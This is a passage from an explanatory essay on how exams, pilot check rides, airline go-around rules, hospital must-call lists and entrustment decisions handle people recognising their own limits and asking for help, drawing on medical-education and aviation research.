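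Milder penalties might make students less cautious, but they can also weaken the incentive to be honest. Rashidi, Rezaei and Meysamie (2025), in *Comparison of Certainty-Based Marking (CBM) and Number Right Scoring (NRS)*, gave medical students in Tehran 1, 2 or 3 marks for a right answer and took off 0, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, depending on whether they claimed low, moderate or high certainty. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected marks are *p*, 3*p* − 1 and 5*p* − 2, which are equal when *p* is 50%. Claiming low certainty gives the highest expected mark below 50% and claiming high certainty does above it, so moderate certainty is never the best choice. A student who is only 51% sure does best by claiming high certainty, which is a bad habit for a future doctor.

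Rashidi and colleagues marked 935 papers from ten exams using both certainty-based and ordinary marking. The average score was 12.27 out of 20 with certainty-based marking and 13.09 with ordinary marking, which contradicts the study's conclusion that certainty-based marking gave higher average scores. Of the 794 papers that passed under ordinary marking, 85 failed under certainty-based marking, while 34 of the 141 that had failed now passed. The study had no other measure of the students' competence, so it cannot show which result was right in any of these cases.

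Although these exams did not count towards the students' progress, many disliked the penalties. In a survey, 67% of respondents thought that even a highly confident wrong answer should carry no penalty. Students in Ljubljana were more favourable after a voluntary revision exam. According to Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students’ Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, 78% thought the method fair and 94% thought it useful, but most would need more practice before it counted towards their grades.

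### "Don't know" in medical progress tests

Much of the research on formula scoring comes from progress tests, in which medical students in every year take the same test, set at the level expected at the end of the course. First-year students cannot know most of the answers, so without a "don't know" option they would spend much of the test guessing. Supporters of the option also want students to get used to recognizing what they do not know.

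But students also choose "don't know" when they know something useful. In 1999 Muijtjens and colleagues made medical students answer the questions they had marked "don't know", and the students did better than chance, so they had lost marks by abstaining.

Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015), in *The don't know option in progress testing*, tested 337 radiology residents in the Netherlands. They split 200 true-or-false questions in half. Each resident first took one half, chosen at random, with formula scoring and a "don't know" option, then the other half with neither. Among residents at the same stage of training, knowledge (measured by the ordinary half) explained 27% of the variation in formula scores, and how often residents chose "don't know" explained another 8%. Those who chose it more often had lower formula scores than others with the same knowledge, and the difference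 was greater for residents who knew more.

Women chose "don't know" slightly more often than men, but they also used it better, so formula scoring did not disadvantage them overall. The option also raised the average reliability of the scores from 0.62 to 0.74. Ravesloot and colleagues therefore describe a choice between bias, which affects some people more than others, and random error from guessing.

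Not every study finds that trade-off. Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, gave 298 Dutch medical students two tests each, one with a "don't know" option and one without. Reliability was higher without the option, at 0.80 and 0.82 on the two tests, compared with 0.73 and 0.77 with it. They used a different statistical method from earlier researchers. They had also left out the hardest questions, which probably reduced blind guessing and so the benefit of preventing it.

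In 2022 Dutch medical schools replaced their progress test with a computerized version that chooses each question according to the student's earlier answers and has no "don't know" option. The largest study, *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025), compared old and new results for 5,914 students at seven schools. Among students with the same old score, those who had left more questions unanswered did better on the new test. In the first year, students who had left one standard deviation more questions unanswered scored about 0.47 standard deviations higher. The figure fell every year, to 0.22 in the fifth.

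As a simplified example, suppose Evans and Ford take a test of 200 true-or-false questions, with one mark off for each error. Evans gets 100 right and 40 wrong and leaves 60 blank. Ford gets 120 right and 60 wrong and leaves 20 blank. Both score 60. If they must then fill in their blanks and can only guess, each can expect 130 right answers in total, because the penalty corrected perfectly for Ford's extra guesses. But if they know enough to get 60% of their blanks right, Evans can expect 136 and Ford only 132.

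The Dutch results therefore suggest that students often left questions blank when they knew something, and that the more cautious ones scored lower than they deserved. The smaller effect in later years could mean that students learned to use the option of leaving a question blank better. It could also mean that older students were less cautious about answering, whether or not their judgement had improved.

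When van Wijk and colleagues grouped students with similar results, the pattern mostly reversed within the fifth-year groups. They suggest that some older students had used the option skilfully enough to hide gaps in their knowledge, but acknowledge that this is speculation. They also formed the groups using the same scores they then compared, which can distort the relationship between those scores. The reversal is much weaker evidence than the trend across all 5,914 students.

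### Honesty or appetite for risk?

Supporters of formula scoring can accept all these findings and still defend it. Ravesloot and colleagues point out that the 8% counts as a distortion only if the test is meant to measure knowledge alone. Doctors also have to judge whether they know enough to act, and examiners may want marks to depend on that judgment too.

The confidence threshold makes this defence less convincing. Suppose a student is 60% sure of an answer to a true-or-false question about treatment and chooses "don't know". On a ward, checking before acting would usually be wise. In the exam, the student gives up an expected 0.2 marks, because the threshold for answering is only 50%. Formula scoring lets students admit ignorance, but those who do so most readily tend to score lower than bolder students with the same knowledge and doubts.

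Certainty-based marking is fairer to cautious students than formula scoring because they can express doubt without giving up the whole mark. A student who is 70% sure and chooses level 1 instead of level 2 loses an expected 0.1 out of a possible 3 marks. Under formula scoring, the same student would lose an expected 0.4 out of 1 by leaving a true-or-false question blank. Cautious students still lose more on questions they know well, and a risk-averse student may never choose level 3.

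A general dislike of risk may not explain why students leave questions blank. Most progress-test studies infer this dislike from the blanks themselves. Leite-Mendes, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of the attitude towards risk/ambiguity on examination grades*, measured it separately, with a questionnaire for medical students in Porto. The students had taken two exams with formula scoring, in immunology (172 students) and microbiology (157), and had left more than a third of the true-or-false questions blank on average. Their attitude to risk did not predict how many they left blank in either exam.

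A student may take risks in daily life and still be careful in exams. A scale specific to medicine, with questions about a cancer screening test of uncertain value, was somewhat more informative. Students with very high or very low aversion to such uncertainty left more blanks on the immunology exam than those in the middle. This pattern did not appear on the microbiology exam, so it may be due to chance. These findings weaken the claim that formula scoring penalizes a personality type, but the scoring is still unfair to students who leave blanks for other reasons, such as low confidence in what they know.

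Some examiners have decided that penalties for wrong answers are not worthwhile. The SAT, a US university admission test, dropped them in 2016. Van Wijk's team suggests ordinary marking to track knowledge, and formula scoring or certainty-based marking if schools also want to develop students' awareness of their limits.

### From the exam to the patient

That second purpose assumes that students learn something from the marking that they later use at work. Examiners at the University of Otago tried to bring marking and work closer together. *Certainty and safe consequence responses provide additional information* (Tweed, Stein and colleagues, 2017) describes an exam that counted, in which 330 fifth-year students each answered 20 questions about patients. The last option was always "I do not know, so would ask someone or seek a reference". Doctors had rated how unsafe each wrong answer would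 be, and a student who gave more than two seriously unsafe answers with high certainty would fail, however many other answers were right.

No student failed for that reason. But students chose to ask someone on only 4.3% of questions, although 26% of their high-certainty answers were wrong. Wrong answers given with high certainty were also more likely to be unsafe than those given with low certainty, but this was not clearly true of the most dangerous answers.

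The marking gave students little reason to choose the last option. They needed 12 right answers for a clear pass, and a wrong answer given with low certainty carried no penalty, so an unsure student was better off guessing and admitting low certainty than asking for help. Tweed and colleagues caution that the results may not reflect how the students would behave in practice.

Repeated testing does not clearly improve students' judgement either. *Self‐monitoring accuracy does not increase throughout undergraduate medical education* reports that medical students monitor their answers fairly well, but no better in later semesters than in earlier ones, except the first semester. *Development of cognitive processing and judgments of knowledge in medical students* (2016), which analysed progress tests, found that students' judgements of their own knowledge became less accurate over the years. Neither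 finding shows what would have happened with different marking. In another trial, *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation* (Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues, 2019), students who used certainty-based marking in practice tests liked their course more but did not score higher in the final exam.

Students' own accounts are more favourable. Those reported in *Certainty rating in pre-and post-tests of study modules*, a paper on an online pharmacy course, suggest that certainty-based marking encourages reflection and makes students more aware of what they are unsure about. But these accounts do not show whether students who admit doubt in an exam also admit it when treating patients. *Knowledge self-monitoring, efficiency, and determinants of self-confidence statement in multiple choice questions* lists the link with behaviour in clinical practice among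 the subjects that still need research.

A medical school could test whether the habit carries over by randomly assigning students to ordinary or certainty-based exams for a year or more, then watching them in simulated night shifts. If certainty-based marking works as its supporters hope, the students who took certainty-based exams should call for help more often in cases they would otherwise get wrong, but not much more often in other cases.

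## Check rides and limits set in advance

A check ride is closer to real work than a written exam because the candidate plans a flight and then flies it with the examiner on board. The eCFR's *§ 61.39 Prerequisites for practical tests* requires candidates to have passed a written knowledge test within the previous 24 calendar months and to have an instructor's signature in their logbook before a check ride. By signing, the instructor certifies that the candidate has trained for the test within the last two calendar months and is prepared for it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2012).

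### A private pilot's check ride

Examiners follow the FAA's *Private Pilot for Airplane Category Airman Certification Standards* (2023), in effect since 31 May 2024 according to the FAA's *Airman Certification Standards* list. The standards divide the test into tasks, such as planning a cross-country flight or landing on a short runway. Each task has knowledge, risk management and skill elements. For each task, examiners normally test every skill but need to choose only one knowledge element and one risk management element, plus anything the candidate got wrong on the written test.

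The oral part of the check ride comes first, and a candidate who fails it does not fly. Examiners build their questions around a realistic trip. In an example from SAFE, an association of flight instructors, the candidate plans a flight to a wedding and the examiner adds complications, such as an FAA inspector who turns up while the candidate is checking the aircraft.

For the weather task, the examiner might choose to test knowledge by asking about at least three kinds of weather reports and forecasts. The risk management element might be the decision whether to go and, once in the air, whether to continue or divert. This includes personal minimums, the worst conditions a pilot has decided to fly in. In a collection of tips from the training company PilotWorkshops, one examiner reports always asking for the lowest cloud base and visibility in which the candidate would make the trip. The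 candidate must show all three skills: get an adequate weather briefing, work out what at least three conditions (such as fog, wind or icing) mean for the flight, and decide whether to go.

In the air, the candidate takes off, lands, navigates, recovers from stalls and flies for a while by instruments alone. The candidate also has to divert to another airport and cope with being lost. The examiner simulates emergencies, adds distractions and keeps asking questions when it is safe.

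A candidate who fails any task fails the test. Candidates typically fail for repeatedly flying outside the tolerances, correcting mistakes too slowly, failing to manage risk, or doing anything that forces the examiner to intervene for safety. If the result of a task is unclear, the candidate must repeat it. After a failure, the examiner may continue only if the candidate agrees. The eCFR's *§ 61.49 Retesting after failure* requires more training before the candidate tries again. The eCFR's *§ 61.43 Practical tests* lets candidates keep credit for the areas they passed if they pass the rest within 60 days.

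Only a few elements deal directly with the candidate's limits.

| Element | What the candidate does | Must the examiner test it? | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (human factors task) | Judges their own fitness to fly and applies their personal minimums to the day's flight or an imagined one | Yes | Awareness of limits |
| Go/no-go decision (weather task) | Decides whether the weather allows the flight | Yes | Skill, and partly awareness of limits |
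| Personal weather minimums (weather task) | Explains what they are and how they reduce risk | No | Awareness of limits |
| Confirmation and expectation bias (human factors task) | Explains how these can mislead a pilot | No | Knowledge of one cause of misjudgement |
| Landings and steep turns | Flies within set tolerances | Yes | Skill |

An examiner may therefore pass a candidate without discussing confirmation bias, which the training organisation blamed for the Blackpool student's accident.

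### Does passing show that a pilot knows when to stop?

About a quarter of private pilot candidates fail the check ride on their first attempt. Epic Flight Academy's *What is a checkride for pilots?* quotes FAA figures for 2023 that put the first-time pass rate at 74.5% for private pilots and 79.3% for all tests. AVweb's *Initial Pilot Certification Passing Rates Trending Down* gives a pass rate for all tests of 80.1% in 2007 and 76.5% in 2017. The written test is easier; Rotate Pilot's *FAA Knowledge Test Pass Rates 2025, by Exam* (2026) reports a pass rate of about 90% for private pilots in 2025.

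These rates do not separate failures for poor judgement from failures for poor landings. Examiners list the failed areas on each notice of disapproval, so the FAA could in principle count the two separately.

A candidate can also prepare for the questions about limits. The standards are public, and companies sell collections of examiners' favourite questions. Someone who answers "3,000 feet and five miles" may have thought hard about their own flying or just memorized the numbers. The examiner does not have to check the answer against the candidate's record.

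The standards do not require candidates to predict how well they will fly, either. Trainees in the FAA's own project could not predict this at the end of their course, so a pilot may well be ready for a check ride without that ability.

Student pilots also have trouble judging how they do on written tests. In one university ground course, students answered the same questions from the FAA's private pilot knowledge exam twice, in a different order, and then rated how consistent they had been. The ratings correlated with their actual consistency at 0.55 after seven weeks, but at only 0.11 after twelve. Consistency is an odd thing to judge, though, and a student could misjudge it while knowing which answers were doubtful.

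Examiners' judgements may also vary. *DPE test rates jumped in 2025* (General Aviation News, 2025) reports that designated examiners, whom the FAA authorizes to give tests, conducted 153,967 practical tests in fiscal year 2025. At the end of the year 1,122 of these examiners were current, which works out to about 137 tests each. In the comments under Blair's *Pass rates on pilot practical tests trend down* (2023), one apparent examiner admits to being lenient if a single manoeuvre goes slightly wrong and the rest are very strong.

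Some flying schools can also test their own students, using check instructors whom the FAA has approved. Airlines that use the FAA's alternative training programme must train their examiners to grade consistently, but there is no equivalent FAA-approved programme for check instructors, as Cairns (2021) points out in *Gold Standards Training and Evaluator Calibration of Pilot School Check Instructors*. ("Calibration" here means bringing examiners' grades into line with agreed reference grades.)

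Cairns found no earlier research on whether such training works for check instructors, and tested it on ten of them. They graded videos of simulator flights before and after the training, and Cairns measured how well they agreed with one another and with the reference grades. Cairns expected every measure to improve, but the results were mixed. The trial had no comparison group, and the instructors had already received highly standardized training, so they may have had little room to improve. They were also grading candidates for an instrument rating, who fly to precise tolerances. Examiners probably agree less about "sound judgment", which the regulations also require but which can't be measured the way altitude or airspeed can.

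Examiners who only watch the flying may miss overconfidence, even if they agree perfectly with one another. In the Finnish study *The interconnection between evaluated and self-assessed performance in full flight simulator training*, eight new graduates of an airline pilot course and eight experienced captains each dealt with two sudden malfunctions. Instructors' ratings of the two groups did not differ significantly, but when the pilots discussed their performance afterwards, the graduates found both tasks easy and underestimated the risks, while the captains were more cautious and talked about possible hazards.

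With only eight pilots in each group, the ratings could easily have missed a real difference in skill. If the graduates did fly as well as the captains, they were right to think they could do the tasks but wrong about how badly things could have gone. The study also found that pilots expect trouble more readily in a simulator than on a real flight. They probably also expect it more readily on a check ride, where they know the examiner will simulate an engine failure.

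An examiner's presence also changes the decision to stop. On a check ride, no friends are waiting at the destination, and a second pilot can take over. Examiners use the wedding scenario to try to recreate the pressure to arrive, but candidates know it is invented.

The weather on the day of the test may give a more realistic picture of whether candidates know their limits. Either the examiner or the candidate may stop a check ride because of bad weather. The examiner then issues a letter of discontinuance, and the candidate has 60 days to finish. Like choosing "don't know" in an exam with formula scoring, stopping neither earns a pass nor counts as a failure. But it takes more time and perhaps money, and many candidates will badly want to get the test over with. A candidate who looks at a doubtful sky and calls off the flight without prompting gives better evidence of knowing their limits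 than one who recites personal minimums.

### Limits fixed before take-off

Personal minimums are an example of a limit set in advance, a rule for when to stop, call someone or refuse. Such a rule replaces a judgement that people often have to make under pressure. A pilot approaching cloud may be frightened, busy and close to home, but could have decided calmly the evening before when to turn back.

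A rule can also help a pilot count together warnings that he would otherwise treat separately. If the Blackpool student had decided before take-off to go home at the second detour, he would have turned back near Clitheroe instead of flying on and hitting a hill. Such a rule is easy to write after the accident, though, and on many days it would end a safe flight.

US law, in the eCFR's *§ 61.89 General limitations*, bars student pilots from flying solo when visibility is below 3 miles by day or 5 miles at night, or when they cannot fly by sight of the ground. They must also obey any limits that an instructor writes in their logbook. *The Student Certificate Only Goes So Far* (2002) describes this as giving instructors the authority to write their own regulations for their students. According to the eCFR, an instructor must renew the permission to fly solo every 90 days, which gives the instructor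 a regular chance to change the limits.

Suppose an instructor writes these limits for a student called Harris:

- Wind of no more than 12 knots, with a crosswind of no more than 6 knots
- Cloud base at least 3,000 feet above the airport
- Visibility of at least 6 miles

One morning the visibility is 10 miles, the cloud base is 3,500 feet, and a 12-knot wind is blowing at 40 degrees to the runway. The crosswind is the wind speed multiplied by the sine of the angle:

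Crosswind = 12 × sin 40° = 7.7 knots

Harris must stay on the ground, however confident Harris feels about crosswind landings. If the wind shifts to 25 degrees from the runway, the crosswind falls to 5.1 knots and Harris may fly.

The student limits stop applying when Harris passes the check ride, so Harris must then set personal minimums. Harris chooses a crosswind of at most 8 knots, a cloud base of at least 3,000 feet and visibility of at least 5 miles, and decides to tighten these by 2 knots, 500 feet and 1 mile for each extra source of risk, such as tiredness, an unfamiliar aircraft or pressure to arrive.

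A friend's wedding is coming up, and the only aircraft available is one that Harris hardly knows. Adjusting for both the wedding and the aircraft changes the limits to a 4-knot crosswind, a 4,000-foot cloud base and 7 miles' visibility. The forecast is for a crosswind of 3 knots, a cloud base of 3,600 feet and 8 miles' visibility. The ordinary minimums would allow the flight, but the cloud is 400 feet too low for the adjusted ones. On the morning itself, the wedding would tempt Harris to accept worse weather than usual, but the rule makes the limits stricter because of it.

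Nobody can enforce these minimums, though. A student must by law follow the instructor's limits, but a qualified pilot can lower a 4,000-foot minimum to 3,500 feet just before a flight. Overconfident pilots may also choose loose minimums. It would help to base them on the pilot's record, such as the strongest crosswind in which an instructor has watched the pilot land well several times.

### Airline crews who land anyway

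Airlines have stricter rules and the means to check whether crews follow them. An approach is "stabilized" when the aircraft is properly set up for landing. Criteria from the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, require this by 1,000 feet above the airport in instrument conditions and 500 feet in visual conditions. The aircraft must be on the correct path with its wheels and flaps in the landing position, no more than 20 knots above its reference landing speed, and normally descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute. If it is not stable by the required height, the crew must go around, which means climbing away and trying again or going elsewhere.

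Crews usually don't go around when an approach is unstable. The Flight Safety Foundation's work on go-arounds found that about 4% of approaches were unstable and that crews continued about 97% of those to landing.

Crews probably learn from experience to ignore the rule to go around from an unstable approach, because most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing. Going around takes time and fuel, and is a demanding manoeuvre. Crews also reach the limit when the flight is nearly over and the runway may already be in sight. A crew slightly too fast at 1,000 feet may reasonably expect to be at the right speed by 500.

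An airline could relax the limit until crews take it seriously, but crews would then have less time to recover from a bad approach. It could instead keep the limit and never make captains justify the cost of going around.

### Lists of when a resident must call

Hospitals decide in advance when a resident must call the senior doctor. The body that accredits US residency programmes requires each programme to set guidelines for this, which typically list events such as a cardiac arrest or a transfer to intensive care. To know when to call, the resident only has to recognize that one of these events has happened, whether or not they feel out of their depth.

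Surgical services at four Harvard teaching hospitals introduced such a list after studying how often residents told attending surgeons about critical events. Residents failed to pass on about a third of these events before the change and about 2% afterwards.

This is a large improvement, but the hospitals compared only the periods before and after the change, without a control group. Residents may have called more often because they knew researchers were checking. More calls also do not prove that patients did better, although an attending who knows about a cardiac arrest can respond to it.

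People seem more likely to obey a limit when stopping disrupts their work less, which may explain why residents followed their rule while airline crews so often break theirs. A phone call takes a few minutes and lets the resident carry on with the work, while a go-around undoes an approach that is almost complete. The comparison is imperfect because the airline figures come from routine flying and the hospital figures from a project to improve communication.

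### Compliance or insight?

Such lists may teach residents to obey rules without teaching them to recognize their own limits. A resident who calls about every transfer to intensive care may not know which of those patients they lack the skill to treat. Worse, they may assume the list is complete and feel safe whenever nothing on it has happened. Harris might similarly set off in weather just inside the minimums without wondering why the cloud base is falling faster than forecast.

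A hospital could test for this effect by counting calls about events that are not on the list. If those calls become rarer after the hospital introduces the list, and the residents' patients are no easier to treat than before, residents are probably relying on the list instead of their own judgement. The Harvard figures cannot show whether this happens, because they cover critical events, where the rule leaves residents little to judge.

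Supporters of must-call lists can reply that residents often have the insight but fail to act on it. Chad, the fictional resident with the feverish patient, was one of them. If the hospital had required a call whenever a child got worse after treatment, he could have made the first call without admitting weakness. A rule requiring another call if he was still worried an hour later would have helped even more, because his worst decision came after the senior doctor told him to wait.

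This seems a good enough reason to use lists for dangerous events that are easy to recognize. A novice can follow such a rule from the first day, long before anyone knows whether their confidence is justified. The calls can also teach insight if the senior doctor asks what the resident thinks is wrong, and how sure they are, before giving their own opinion. But hospitals can't list every situation that might be beyond a resident's ability, so when a patient merely seems "not quite right", the resident still has to decide whether to call.

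## Asking for help and being trusted to work alone

A senior doctor who goes home for the night trusts the resident to call if a patient seems "not quite right". Before leaving, the senior doctor has to judge what the resident can do and whether the resident will notice and admit that something is too difficult. Senior doctors in teaching hospitals make this judgement every day, and over the past two decades medical educators have tried to make it more systematic.

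### Levels of supervision

Many training programmes now divide a doctor's work into entrustable professional activities (EPAs), which are pieces of ordinary work that a supervisor can watch, such as treating a patient with gallbladder disease. Ten Cate and Chen (2020), in *The ingredients of a rich entrustment decision*, define EPAs as activities that supervisors may hand over to trainees, under differing levels of supervision, as trainees become competent enough.

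The American Board of Surgery (2023), which certifies US surgeons, uses four levels of supervision. Suppose a resident called Jones is learning to remove gallbladders:

1. **Limited participation.** Jones knows what a new medical graduate should know and has very basic skills. The attending surgeon shows and explains the operation.
2. **Direct supervision.** Jones knows the steps and can use the instruments, but may not know exactly where to cut. The attending actively helps to keep the operation moving.
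3. **Indirect supervision.** Jones can do a straightforward removal, but may still need the attending for a badly inflamed gallbladder.
4. **Practice ready.** Jones can do the operation unsupervised.

Knowing one's limits matters most from the third level on. Under indirect supervision, the attending is no longer there to see that an operation has become difficult, so Jones has to recognize this and call the attending. Jones may also be at different levels for different operations, such as the third for gallbladder surgery and the first for bowel surgery.

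Supervisors also adjust their decisions to the patient. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making* (Holzhausen, Maaz and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to watch a senior medical student take the history of a 29-year-old woman with a cough, or only listen to the student's summary afterwards. The doctor might decide differently for a 49-year-old man with a cough and chest pain, because missing something could be much more dangerous.

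Educators call these on-the-spot choices ad hoc entrustment, and a supervisor can reverse them the next day. Summative entrustment gives a trainee lasting permission to do one activity at a stated level. Kleijer, Pool and colleagues (2026), in *Subjectivity in Entrustment Decision-Making in the Clinical Workplace*, compare it to a licence restricted to that activity. A team usually makes this decision from many earlier observations. It is riskier than an ad hoc decision, as *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment* points out. An attending who writes that a trainee could have done this morning's operation alone is judging a finished operation, whereas a summative decision covers future patients.

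US general surgery programmes began using EPAs to assess residents in July 2023, ahead of a certification requirement that starts in 2028, according to *Experience With EPAs During the Year of Progressive Engagement* (2025). The American Board of Surgery acknowledges that the profession previously inferred residents' readiness from the number of operations they had done, their test results and their programme director's word.

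### What supervisors look for

In 2008 Tara Kennedy and colleagues in Canada observed hospital teams and interviewed supervisors about how they decide whether a trainee can work independently. The supervisors considered whether the trainee was knowledgeable and skilled, conscientious, truthful, and able to recognize their own limits.

A night-time phone call shows why supervisors want all four qualities. Jones, a resident, calls the attending at home at two in the morning about a patient who has developed a fever after surgery. The attending cannot see the patient and must rely on Jones's account. Jones needs enough knowledge to recognize which findings matter, and must have been conscientious enough to examine the patient properly. If the attending asks for a blood result that Jones forgot to check, Jones must be truthful and say so instead of guessing. Jones also needs the discernment to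 realize when a patient is beyond them. Without it, even a skilled, careful and honest resident will not call, and will report in the morning that the night went well because they believe it did.

One supervisor told Kennedy's team that he trusted a particular trainee because "when he doesn't know, he comes and asks". Other supervisors seem to agree. Ten Cate and Chen reviewed ten studies of how supervisors decide whom to trust, and eight mentioned recognizing one's limits or asking for help. They put this discernment under the broader heading of humility, because a trainee who recognizes a limit must also be willing to admit it. They also added a fifth quality, agency, or being proactive. Kleijer and colleagues note that humility and agency can seem to conflict. A trainee may reasonably wonder whether a supervisor would prefer them to ask for help or carry on without it.

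This agreement shows what supervisors value, but not whether the trainees they trust are safer. Ten Cate and Chen also chose the studies they considered most important instead of searching for all of them.

Supervisors have to infer a novice's discernment from behaviour, and some of the signs they use are poor. Choo, Arora and colleagues (2014), in *How Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?*, analysed interviews with 90 attending physicians and residents at the University of Chicago. Attendings said they used a resident's apparent confidence to gauge ability, although some saw overconfidence as a warning. But the residents in Friedman's study were overconfident more often than the students, so a confident manner is weak evidence of ability. Many of the Chicago attendings also relied on impressions from the first day or first night on call when deciding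 how much to trust a resident later in the rotation, which gives residents who know this a good reason to look confident early on.

Supervisors can also disagree about the same trainee. Kleijer and colleagues report that in large sets of workplace ratings, differences between supervisors often explain more of the variation than differences between trainees. They argue that some of this disagreement is legitimate, because experts notice different things. That is a good reason to combine several supervisors' opinions, but it also makes one supervisor's rating weak evidence that a trainee can work alone.

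### Predicting what a trainee will do with future patients

In the United States, committees of senior doctors decide how much supervision a trainee will need in future. Schumacher, Michelson and colleagues (2022), in *Making prospective entrustment decisions*, interviewed 23 members of these committees at medical schools and in residency programmes. They found that the decisions depended most on whether a trainee knows their limits and seeks help. This makes sense, because no committee can test a trainee on every problem that might come up. A trainee who reliably recognizes an unfamiliar problem and calls someone is fairly safe even when nobody foresaw it.

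Yet the committees often lacked good information about trainees' performance. Most members said they presumed trainees were ready and moved them on unless there were "red flags". *Knowing Limits, Seeking Help Are Major Factors in Entrustment Decisions* (2022), from Cincinnati Children's, reports that Schumacher, who has studied assessment for decades, was not surprised by this and called for more data on these two abilities in particular. The study included only 23 interviews, so it cannot show how often committees promote trainees who are not ready.

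Waiting for red flags is an especially poor way to judge discernment. Suppose Jones has rarely called anyone at night and no patient has come to harm. Jones may have been able to handle every case. Or some cases may have been too difficult, and Jones either did not notice or noticed and kept quiet, but the patients recovered anyway. The record would be the same in all three situations. To tell them apart, the committee would need to know about the difficult cases in which Jones did not call.

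Simulation can provide some of this information. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada's *Entrustable Professional Activities for Surgical Foundations* (2021) includes the first steps in treating critically ill surgical patients. It lists recognizing one's own limits and getting help or handing over the patient as an important feature of this task at this early stage of training. Supervisors may observe the task in a simulation, so they can give every trainee the same deteriorating patient and see when each one calls for help.

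Virginia Commonwealth University has tried to measure discernment even earlier, in medical students who have not yet started working on the wards. In *Knowing Their Limits*, DiGiovanni, Pedram and colleagues (2019) followed 215 students through three practical exams that included questions such as "Do I have cancer?" and "Am I going to need surgery?" The correct response was to say that they would have to ask the attending or gather more information. Students did so 86.5% of the time in the first exam, 89.5% in the second and 92.2% in the third. They received some teaching about discernment between exams, but the improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069), and the study had no untaught comparison group.

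The test also has a flaw that a larger sample would not fix. Deferring was always the right response, so a student who said "I'll have to ask" to every question would get full marks. On a ward, that student would call the attending too often. The exam therefore measures restraint, which is useful in a second-year student who might otherwise tell a patient they have cancer. To measure whether students know when to defer, examiners would have to include questions that students should answer themselves.

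### Asking the person who grades you

Even a trainee who judges their own limits well may not want to reveal a doubt, because the doctor who can help often also assesses them. In *Preserving professional credibility*, Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues (2009) studied how trainees deal with this at three Canadian teaching hospitals. They observed medical teams for 216 hours, then held 36 longer interviews, using videos of invented situations to draw out reasons that people do not usually mention. Across the two stages, 124 people took part.

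Trainees believed that asking too often, or about the wrong things, would damage their credibility. They used four strategies to protect it:

- They built a case for why the question was important.
- They saved questions for a good moment.
- They worked out a plan before asking.
- They chose carefully whom to ask.

Some of these habits are good for patients and for learning. A resident who calls with a plan has had to think about the problem, and the supervisor can see how well. Saving questions for a good moment is riskier, because a patient may get worse in the meantime. Residents who are used to building a convincing case before they ask may also be less likely to raise a question based only on vague unease.

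Residents in Amsterdam described similar calculations. For *An act of performance* (2021), Jansen, Stalmeijer and colleagues interviewed 18 of them, half near the start of their training and half near the end. Some residents said they never asked for help, or were reluctant to use the phrase, so the interviewer began by talking about "checking" or "consulting" instead. All the residents put safe patient care first, but they weighed it against showing that they could work independently, keeping their credibility and becoming accepted members of the team. One said that asking people who also had to assess her "immediately creates a risk".

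Junior residents wanted someone to confirm that their decisions were right, while senior residents worried that asking too many questions would give them a lasting reputation for being indecisive. Because trainees get less supervision as they advance, those working most independently may also feel least free to ask for help.

Residents found it easier to ask nurses and other residents, who often worked close by and did not formally assess them. Sometimes these colleagues also knew more. One resident preferred to ask about ultrasound scans from a fellow resident who was better at them than the supervisor. Residents also tested questions on colleagues before going to the supervisor. They asked a nurse or another resident whether a heart tracing looked abnormal and was worth raising, so that they could be surer their question was sensible.

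Patients may well benefit from these conversations, but the supervisor never hears many of the resident's doubts. A supervisor who hears only the polished questions may think the resident is more certain than they are. This may be one reason Schumacher's committees had so little information, since trainees have an incentive to hide what the committees most want to know.

Residents who fear losing credibility wait until they are less sure of a decision before asking for help, much as marking rules change how sure a student should be before answering an exam question. Imagine that a mistake would do 20 units of harm, that a call would always prevent it, and that each call takes 1 unit of the doctors' time. The resident should then call whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1/20, or 5%. If the resident also expects to lose 3 units of credibility with each call, calling will seem worthwhile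 only when the chance is above 4/20, or 20%. A resident who is 90% sure of a decision sees a 10% chance of a mistake, and so will keep quiet when they should call. Calibration training would not help if the resident's confidence is already perfectly calibrated.

Residents may overestimate how much asking for help will count against them. One of the Chicago attendings in the study by Choo and colleagues complained about residents who did not stay in touch: "if you're not calling to check in, then I don't trust your judgment". In Sturman, Jorm and Parker's *With a grain of salt?* (2020), a study of 16 trainee general practitioners in Australia, trainees saw asking for help as a way to show their supervisors that they were safe. One found that patients seemed "oddly reassured" to hear that their doctor was unsure and would ask someone more experienced.

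Some supervisors make it hard to ask for help. A Dutch resident described one who arrived holding a sandwich and announced that they had 25 minutes for eight patients. The resident did not yet understand why the supervisor had chosen one kind of scan over another, and had no chance to find out during the meeting. Sturman and colleagues concluded that a supervisor's response to one request strongly influences whether the trainee asks again. Time of day also matters. A Chicago interviewee said that after 11 p.m. a patient had to be sicker to justify a call.

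All these studies rely largely on what people say about themselves, and doctors may not want to admit that they stayed silent while a patient was at risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their residents insisted that not asking had never compromised a patient's safety, but the researchers were not sure that patients always got the best possible care. The interviews also don't show whether residents who ask more often get worse assessments. A training programme could find out by logging the calls and comparing them with the assessments of residents who had similar skills and patients.

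### Not noticing and not speaking up

When a trainee does not call for help, it matters whether they missed the problem or noticed it and kept quiet. For *Overextending* (2022), Kshetrapal, Teunissen and Eppich interviewed 17 trainees, mostly from one medical centre in Chicago, about times when they had gone beyond what they thought they could do. One emergency medicine resident knew before he started that he was not comfortable putting in a drip using ultrasound, but he had agreed to do it. After a couple of failed attempts, he apologized to the patient and found a nurse trained in the technique.

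A surgical resident said he answered "yeah" when supervisors asked if he felt comfortable doing a procedure, though he privately doubted he would succeed. He expected that if he admitted he was scared of failing to insert a breathing tube, the attending would do it himself. So even a well-meaning supervisor can discourage honesty by taking over, because the trainee loses a chance to practise.

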